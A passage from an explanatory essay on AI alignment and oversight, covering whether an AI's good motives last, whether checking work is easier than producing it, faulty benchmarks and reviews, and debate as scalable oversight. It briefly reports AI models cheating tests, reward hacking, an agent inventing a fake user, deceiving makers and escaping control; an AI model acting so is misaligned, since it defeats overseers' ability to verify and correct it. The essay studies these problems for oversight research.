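Others draw a much more hopeful conclusion from evolution. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Large language models learn to predict text and have no such need, so he concludes that they have no drive to survive or dominate. In his view, they absorb human values from the writing they learn from.

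He also argues that no intelligence could work without such values, because they determine which options are worth considering. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, and the real world has far more possibilities. An AI that tried to judge every option by how many paperclips it would produce would never finish. On this view, an AI couldn't lose its values as it became more capable, because its capability depends on them.

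Chess engines don't examine all 30⁶⁰ possibilities either, and they beat the best human players with winning as their only goal. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can shorten a search, but says that most of them work only for particular kinds of problem. He says there is zero chance that a language model would suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in human writing makes the idea plausible. But human writing contains plenty of deceit, and the agent in Christiano's account, which ran on a language model, invented a second user to get its way. Heylighen's account is also hard to use as reassurance that good motives would last, because he holds that a language model takes its goals from its users' prompts and so has no good motives of its own.

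### Controlling an AI and sharing its goals

Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory, is that a regulator needs a different response for every disturbance that calls for one. If a greenhouse can go wrong in ten ways, each with its own remedy, a controller with four remedies can handle only four of them. Ashby and Roger Conant also proved that the simplest fully successful regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes from this that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one.

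That is a serious problem if the AI is working against them, since they would need a response to every move it might make. But if the AI shares their goals, they don't need to counter its moves, any more than the club player needed to foresee the moves of an engine on the same side. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter, who say that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. They add that its designers get to choose its goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help. (Ashby's law would still matter inside such an AI, which would have to regulate its own parts and successors. Ellen and Landry's argument is about that problem.)

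The uncontrollability thesis that Yampolskiy defends is that people can't have both complete control and complete safety. He illustrates it with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
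- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that explicit control can never be complete, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey without disobeying. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge. The other two types of control give up some control for some safety, but guarantee neither.

All of this could be true of an AI with excellent motives. Yampolskiy calls the car that drives to the gym "human-friendly" but still considers such an AI unsafe, because he thinks a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values were better than people's and therefore different from theirs. But an adviser can also be useful by finding better ways to reach the same goal, as the chess engine did.

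### Motives that correct themselves

On another view, greater capability could improve an AI's motives. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley argues that an AI whose motives start out roughly good will tend to make them better. A capable AI that cares what people want could work out that its makers probably made mistakes and would want it to correct them. It would then study what people value and adjust its goals to match.

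Dearnaley sets three requirements. First, the AI must be willing to change how it ranks outcomes, and must see that it can't use its present ranking to decide whether to replace it, because the answer would always be no. Second, it must care about what people want. Third, its changes must add up to progress without ever taking it outside the range of motives from which it would keep improving, which would require serious research ability.

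Whether the first requirement contradicts goal-content integrity depends on the AI's final goal. If that goal is to keep patients alive as long as possible, the AI has a reason to resist any correction that would let them refuse treatment. But if the goal is to help patients live as they would want to, learning that a patient wants to stop treatment is new information. The AI can change its plans, and even its idea of a good life, without changing its final goal.

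An AI may have a mixture of motives, and some of them may interfere with its learning new values. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn others. Dearnaley accepts that an AI with no interest in what people want would be outside the bowl. Nobody knows how wide the bowl is, or whether developers could reliably start an AI inside it.

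### Impossibility or risk?

Of the arguments that good motives won't last or won't help, only Ellen and Landry's concludes that disaster is certain, and they haven't established its step about uncontrolled effects. Yampolskiy's paradox proves that perfect obedience is impossible, but an AI could have good motives without obeying perfectly. The arguments about changing concepts, reflection, competition and the pull of power show only that there are risks, and the seriousness of those risks depends on the AI's motives and situation.

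Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a proof of impossibility would have to show, among other things, that no AI could rewrite itself many times while knowably keeping the total risk of corrupting its goals low. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance that the AI's goals are still intact after 1,000 rewrites is about 37%. But if the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2%, however many rewrites there are. A more capable AI might make more drastic changes to itself, but it might also be better at checking them. Nobody has shown that the risk must grow faster than the AI's ability to reduce it.

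## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

If a very capable AI can have good motives and keep them, people still need to find out whether a particular AI has them. The verification claim is that people can't find this out. The main reason to doubt the claim is the asymmetry of verification, which means that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't solve a hard sudoku in a week can check a finished one in a minute or two, so perhaps people can supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. Nearly all the examples are about checking an AI's work rather than its motives, so it matters why checking is easy when it is.

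### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time but that may be very hard to find.

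Suppose someone has a list of 40 whole numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly 1,000,000. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying one subset a second would take about 35,000 years. But if a friend claims to have found a subset that works, the friend can write it down as the certificate. Checking it takes at most 39 additions, plus a look at the list to make sure the numbers are on it.

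One better way to search is to split the list into two halves of 20, work out the million or so possible sums for each half, and look for a sum from each half that together make 1,000,000. A laptop can do that in seconds. But the work still doubles each time the list grows by two numbers, while the checker has only two more additions to do. No known method avoids this kind of growth for every list.

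A "no" is harder to prove. If no subset adds up to 1,000,000, there may be no short proof that the friend could write down.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate to check an answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the open question as whether a computer can also solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose answers it can verify in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

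Certificates appeal to people worried about the capability gap because the checker can be far less clever than the solver. A person can check the subset by doing the 39 additions, without knowing how the solver found it. The Lean proofs that came with some of OpenAI's mathematics work the same way, except that a computer checks them.

### Leike's case for evaluation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most of ordinary life as well as in formal problems. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers spend much less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it. If employers learned nothing from these evaluations, Leike says, promotions and firings would be more or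 less random.

He also uses figures from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Reviewers probably do better than chance, but two committees can agree on a paper because both missed the same mistake.

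*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives an example from programming that is closer to what overseers would do. A language model writes an entire code base, and a person has to review it. The person will miss subtle bugs, as code reviewers always have. But if a second model points to one line and supplies an input that makes the line do the wrong thing, the person can check that report, which is much easier than finding the bug.

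The input serves as a certificate that the code has a bug. Nothing so simple could certify that the code has no bugs, just as the friend with the list of numbers couldn't easily show that no subset works. (How far AI critics of this kind can help a weaker judge is a question of its own.)

Leike's larger plan is for AI systems to do most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble even without AI, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others, who would each have to solve it themselves.

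This is a fair point about honest colleagues, but it doesn't cover an AI with bad motives. Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a hidden flaw in the model. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick could read the training code and see nothing wrong. Leike also thinks that if a reviewer doesn't dare run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than checking it.

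He lists other exceptions. Signing a name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very difficult to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without a laboratory, so shops sell many that don't contain what is on the label.

### Why AI learns fastest where checking is easy

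Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares how hard tasks are to do with how hard they are to check. Some are much easier to check, such as solving a sudoku or building a website like Instagram. The website takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard to check as to do, because checking the answer usually means doing the sum again. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

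The Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A visitor can see that the photos load but can't see whether the site is leaking passwords.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can check a program without reading it. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, but they can then use them to check any number of attempts.

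Wei's verifier's law is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

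These properties matter in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training favours whatever scored well. Fast checks allow more adjustments, and accurate checks make each adjustment more useful. Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. It can look for the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones, for example. Measuring the outer hexagon shows whether a new arrangement is better, so nobody has to understand how the system found it.

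Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He points out that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without his first four properties of easily verified tasks would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with. He also claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, but doesn't offer a way to measure either, though his reasoning about training seems sound without strict proportionality.

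If Wei is roughly right, AI will pull ahead of people soonest in subjects where people can check its results. That is better than the reverse, but a long record of correct answers to checkable questions may be weak evidence of how well an AI answers questions people can't check.

### Wentworth's objection

Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw the wrong lesson from computer science when they cite NP to show that checking an answer is easier than producing it. NP by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier for other problems. It also doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are easy to check.

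He offers a counterexample about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, explains that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt.

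The reason is that, for any such procedure, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program loops forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will loop forever. Either way, the procedure is wrong about that program.

### Sending it back

Most replies to Wentworth's post accept the mathematics but question whether it matters to an overseer, who has to judge only the program in front of her, not every possible program. If that program has no loops and never calls itself, she can quickly see that it halts. CSER makes the related point that formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, is not futile despite the halting problem.

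One commenter argues that an overseer can reject an answer that is hard to check and ask for a clearer one, like a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can make a twelve-inch pile, which nobody will need to measure. If he makes one that is 6.000001 inches tall, the customer can ask him to make it taller instead of buying precision instruments or settling what "tall" means for a heap of sand. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts might receive one that searches arithmetic for a contradiction and stops only when it finds one. She can tell the programmer to try again instead of working out whether arithmetic contains a contradiction.

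Another commenter says that Wentworth's example leaves out the certificate, which is the evidence that a checker in NP receives along with the answer. The programmer in the halting example supplies a program but no reason to believe that it halts. The customer can insist on a proof and reject any proof she can't follow.

This reply also deals with another counterexample from the thread, numbers that are the product of two primes. Producing one takes only a multiplication. Someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it is the right kind of number, and factoring large numbers is very hard. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker can multiply them and use a standard test to confirm that each is prime. The encrypted dog is similar, since anyone with the key can decrypt the file and look. In these cases, the difficulty of checking depends on what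 the producer is willing to reveal.

A producer with bad motives would be less helpful. A commenter defending Wentworth's post argued that an adversary would search for work that fools both the checker and her methods. She would think such work was fine and wouldn't send it back.

The commenter with the sand pile replied that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole but fairly easy to confirm a correct report of one. He said a better counterexample would be a hole that people struggled to confirm even after someone reported it. The defender answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen one is weak evidence that they are rare. The first commenter replied that he had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and that laypeople could recognise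 the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He added that someone who claims to have found a hole in software can settle the dispute by using it to break in.

That is a good answer for software, which is why software is a favourable case. An overseer can't safely test whether an AI would betray her by giving it the chance.

### Easier than building it, but still too hard

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which explains why he and Paul Christiano expect such different things from AI. He thinks most of the goods in his house have faults he didn't notice when he bought them. A badly placed screen, for example, can give someone a sore neck, and the cause isn't obvious until they look into it. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have the same kind of faults, because the people ordering it won't know what to look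 for.

One reply is that checking an answer can be difficult and still be easier than producing it. For example, someone who is a poor judge of chairs will usually do better to buy one than to build one, and the chair doesn't have to be perfect.

The reply is right about chairs, but an overseer who wants to know whether an AI is safe needs a check that is good enough, not just one that is easier than building the AI. Wentworth argues in the same thread that a single property people can't check for is enough to cause a disaster if their survival depends on it. One of his candidates is whether the AI is strategically deceiving people. He adds that people can hand the easily checked parts of a problem to someone else, so the parts that are hard to check become the bottleneck.

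Another commenter distinguishes two cases in which work is hard to verify. In the first, the reviewer knows she is unsure and can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. In the second, dangerous case, she is confident but wrong. The commenter thinks this rarely happens to good reviewers. That may be true of programmers reviewing each other's code, but they seldom face a much cleverer colleague who is trying to make them overconfident.

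### What rejection costs

If overseers reject every answer they can't check, they also lose correct work. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and overseers can check only 30. If the checkable answers are right as often as the rest, the overseers will keep 27 correct answers and reject 63 other correct ones.

Leike describes an AI that writes a program relying on a hunch that a certain number is prime, but can't give any evidence for it. (Real primes are easy to test, but this one stands for any reliable hunch that an AI can't explain.) The overseers have to reject the program because they can't tell whether the hunch is right or the AI is trying to sneak in a bug. They may then have to use a much slower program.

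In other cases there may be no substitute. Leike discusses an AI that is excellent at predicting what happens inside the human body but can't explain its predictions. Doctors could test a drug it designed on volunteers, but the trial wouldn't reveal side effects that take a very long time to appear. If doctors refuse every drug of this kind, some patients will go without a safe cure. The physicists who are holding back OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof face a milder version of the same problem, because if the proof is correct, their caution is delaying a real discovery.

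Leike calls the extra burden of being unable to trust an AI an "alignment tax". He thinks people could accept a high tax on alignment research, because an AI doing that research wouldn't be competing in a market with less trustworthy systems. A company selling software or medicine might find it harder to turn down work that its rivals would accept unchecked. Leike also says that, without a better method, people would have to do the uncheckable tasks themselves. That works only for tasks people can do.

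### When the asymmetry holds

An overseer can rely on an answer being easier to check than to produce only if she knows what would count as a right answer and has evidence short enough to follow. For many tasks nobody knows what would count as a right answer, and some claims have no short evidence. Pointing to numbers in a list that add up to a target shows that the target can be reached, and an input that makes a program fail shows that it has a bug. But a claim about how a program behaves on every possible input may have no short proof.

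The overseer must also be able to recognise when she doesn't understand something, and be free to reject it. Because she will sometimes be confident and wrong, she must be able either to test the work safely before relying on it or to recover from a mistake.

A sudoku solution meets all of these conditions, even if the solver is a superintelligence hostile to the checker. Ordinary software meets most of them, at least when someone can run it in isolation. An AI's assurance that it has good motives is much harder to check, because it comes with no proof that we can verify and concerns what the AI would do in untested situations.

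## Where does checking stop being easier?

Much of what people want from AI is work like a safety report, a household product or a thousand changes to a company's software. Unlike a sudoku solution, this work can be as hard to check as to do, even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. There are five common reasons.

### Nobody agrees on what counts as good

Some tasks have no clear standard for a good answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call these tasks fuzzy, in contrast to crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down what makes something look like a bus. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are worried about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy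 tasks", on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

Their main example is deciding whether a new AI is safe to release. Since researchers can't safely give the AI a chance to do serious harm, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how it answers questions designed to test its honesty or how weaker models behave in experiments. Someone must then judge how well each result predicts what the AI will do after release, without known correct answers to check that judgment against.

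Somebody must also judge what the results show together. Suppose that each of ten studies has a 30% chance of clearing an AI that is secretly working against its makers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all ten studies would clear the AI if it were, the chance that all ten clear it is at least 10%. A reader could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident in the combined result.

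Asking for a proof doesn't help when the person checking it lacks a clear standard to judge it by. A commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of someone choosing the fridge that best fits their long-term values. An AI could supply a proof that a particular fridge is best, but the shopper couldn't check it, because they don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

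People who buy fridges are mostly content with them. An optimist can say that good judgement rarely needs an exact standard, and Leike's examples of football fans and phone buyers support that. But a safety assessment has less room for error than choosing a fridge, where a shopper can live with the second-best, and the assessors have never assessed a system more capable than themselves.

### The test is wrong

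Programmers often avoid vague standards by writing tests that a program must pass, but these tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, with tests that automatically accept or reject an AI's solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It reported that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass could come from memory rather than skill. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

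The auditors looked at problems that models kept failing, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept bad work are more dangerous for an overseer, but this method tends to miss them because the model appears to have succeeded and nobody has a reason to look again.

An AI may also exploit a weak test. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. Most real tasks are possible, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

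The optimistic answer is that people can repair a bad test and use the repaired version for every later attempt. This is an advantage over judging each answer afresh, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Faults are easier to notice when the test rejects good programmers' work and they complain than when it passes bad programs and nobody comments.

### The checker lacks a crucial fact

Wentworth attributes the hidden faults in ordinary goods to incentives. If buyers don't notice a fault, it doesn't affect what they buy, so the manufacturer has little reason to pay to fix it. He and Christiano argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines blow hot air out of a window, and warm outside air seeps into the building to replace it, but a buyer standing in front of one feels only the cold air.

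Wentworth suspects that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would explain why Christiano expects people to hand most alignment research to AI systems. Several commenters reject this guess. One says that Christiano is good at hiring because he thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Wentworth and Christiano may disagree more about how often the faults buyers miss are serious than about whether buyers miss faults.

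Products can also have hidden strengths. One commenter says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. He also asks how much research Wentworth has in mind, since anyone who studies a product for long enough will find something to improve. Another reply says that investigating many products in depth could settle the question, but would take a lot of resources.

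Software is a clearer case. Suppose someone building an app pays a contractor to write a large chunk of the code. The buyer can run the code to see whether it seems to work, but it might have a security hole that opens only in response to an input the buyer would never think to try. Some tools can prove things about programs, but the buyer would first have to state in a formal language exactly what the code should do. A commenter in the same thread thinks this would take at least as much work as writing the code. Even then, he expects a good security specialist would be suspicious of the tool's assumptions.

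A reviewer may miss a crucial fact even when it is simple. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI research assistant that writes a test of whether another model is scheming, then saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human reviewer might check the experiment's logic carefully and never think about the file name, because a human colleague would be unlikely to make that mistake.

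The best reply to Wentworth is that buyers don't have to check everything alone. They can read reviews, hire a specialist or use open-source code that many others have inspected. The buyer of the app could pay a second programmer to look for flaws. Relying on others like this works as long as one of them knows the relevant fact or how to find it.

### The harm comes later

Some faults take years to appear. Food companies sold hydrogenated vegetable oil for decades before its effects on the heart became clear, and inspecting the oil when it first went on sale would not have revealed them. A commenter in Wentworth's thread lists hydrogenated oil alongside zeppelins, supersonic airliners and other ideas that looked good until people built and sold them.

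Even after a failure, the cause may be hard to find. The thread gives the example of a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, and a mistake by any of them ruins it. The product launches once and fails. The worker who built the backup yellow connector still can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

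Scientists can usually correct a mistake even if they discover it late. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may not get the chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment, because developers could release a dangerous AI before anyone found the error.

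Christiano is more hopeful about learning in advance. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers didn't intend, in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work. If AI systems behave well in training only to deceive their makers, he thinks there is a better than even chance that researchers will be able to study this too. Studying an early, harmless version of a disaster would be very valuable. But today's experiments use models that are weaker than people in important ways. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often write down their intentions as they reason. A remedy that works on them might not work on a model that is better at hiding what it is doing.

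### There is too much to check

Work that is easy to check one piece at a time can still overwhelm the people checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes into the product. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

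A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The additional changes were larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes rather than routine work. Meanwhile, each reviewer's load doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did.

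He and colleagues warn that the size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Engineers reversed changes at a steady rate, so there is also no sign that quality fell in the short run. This is reassuring about bugs that cause trouble quickly, but it is weaker evidence about security holes that nobody has found yet.

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, thinks companies should stop requiring human code review. He argues that AI agents can now serve every purpose of review faster and more cheaply, and that requiring people to approve code written by agents is a dead end. He may be right about the economics, but a company that follows his advice needs a reason to trust the reviewing agents that doesn't depend on people reading all the code.

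Mathematicians also had a lot to check in October 2026, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts at once. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. If each manuscript needed the 12 hours of reviewing that Leike estimates for a conference paper, one person would need 8,664 hours to review them all, or more than four years of full-time work. This estimate is crude, since some manuscripts overlap and some are much harder than others, but it suggests that a reader could easily spend longer checking one of these proofs than the model spent producing it.

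### What a Lean proof settles

A computer can do much of this checking when a result comes with a proof in Lean. If Lean accepts a complete proof that adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem is true as stated in the code. It doesn't matter how long the proof is, whether any human could have found it, or whether the author is honest, and no one has to wait twenty years to learn whether the result holds.

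Lean also reduces what people have to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published a document presenting ten earlier results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives its length as 249 pages. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages. They need to read the formal statements and the definitions those statements use, and decide whether these mean what the authors claim.

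That decision can be difficult, and Lean can't make it for them. In November, the physicists who had been holding back OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof released its Lean code, and then the full manuscript. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the official description of the prize problem rules out a weak form of "existence" unless the proof also establishes certain other properties, and he says OpenAI has proved only this weak form. Woit is a fierce critic of the whole project, and OpenAI had claimed to solve only part of the problem. But if he is right, the code could be flawless and the company's announcement still misleading. The physicists seem to have worked mostly on a related question. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that, in assessing the pure Yang–Mills material, they mainly checked that the Lean statements agree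 with the claims in ordinary language.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the expression

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI model a bad proof of this fact, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model quietly fixed the mistake and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

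The same thing can happen in serious research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. In one step, the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem may therefore be proved even though the paper, which people would learn from, still needs ordinary review.

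Most of the October results have no such protection, so people must check them in the usual way. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day of the release show one danger of this. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. A company representative also said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

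Little had changed by the end of November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and admits that some unformalised results may be flawed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those not verified in Lean. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, which would leave fewer results unverified. Mathematicians would still have to decide which results are new and which are worth knowing.

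### Which problems grow with the capability gap?

A reviewer can be overwhelmed without being less capable than the AI. The engineers in He and colleagues' study were reviewing the kind of code they wrote themselves, but there was more of it. More reviewers or better tools would help. The problem grows as AI gets faster and cheaper, which could happen even if it never became more capable.

The delay before a problem appears doesn't depend on the capability gap either. A side effect that takes twenty years to appear will take twenty years whether a chemist or a superintelligence designed the drug. However, a more capable AI could make that delay much more harmful, because people may be unable to remove an AI that has taken control of something they need as easily as they would replace a bad air conditioner.

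Tests can be faulty and standards unclear even without a capability gap. People wrote the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified, and two equally clever friends can disagree about what makes a good life. A wider gap makes both problems worse. A more capable AI will be better at finding whatever a faulty test wrongly accepts. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to increasingly use concepts unfamiliar to people, who would then have to judge the assessments without knowing what a good one looks like.

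Missing facts are the problem most closely tied to the capability gap. The person who bought the contractor's code could hire another programmer who understood it. If an AI's work depends on something no human understands, there is no human specialist to hire. Unless the AI can put its evidence into a form that a simple program can check, such as a Lean proof, the only expert available to check the work may be another AI.

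## Can other AI systems help a weaker judge?

If only another AI has the expertise to check an AI's work, people need a way to use that expertise without taking the other AI's word for everything. Researchers in the field of scalable oversight look for such methods. They aim to have AI systems do the hard parts of checking and leave a question small enough for a person to answer without help.

### Critics, and critics of critics

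The simplest method is the critique, such as the bug report in Leike's code review example. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so making every model larger doesn't obviously help the human judge.

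A reviewer can dismiss a false bug report by running the code, but a false criticism of a drug trial's design is harder to dismiss, because she may understand the criticism no better than the trial. A second critic could challenge the first, but that challenge might be faulty too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the exchange continue until it reaches a point that a person can judge.

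### How a debate works

In a debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a model by having copies of it play both sides many times and adjusting it towards whatever wins. Afterwards, they can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

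Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. The judge may never hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. But if both debaters are strong, each has chosen the objection the other will find hardest to answer, so this one line of argument is evidence about all the others.

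Their example from mathematics shows how a debate narrows. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

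| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob disputes the claim about 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. For a range of about 1.1 trillion numbers, she would need 40 additions and one check, although she could never have counted the primes herself. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had to dispute a correct count, and he would have lost at the last check.

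Debates about ordinary work could narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that writes a large change to a program while a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step that relies on an outside library. The coder cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company uses a different version. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

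### What the theory promises

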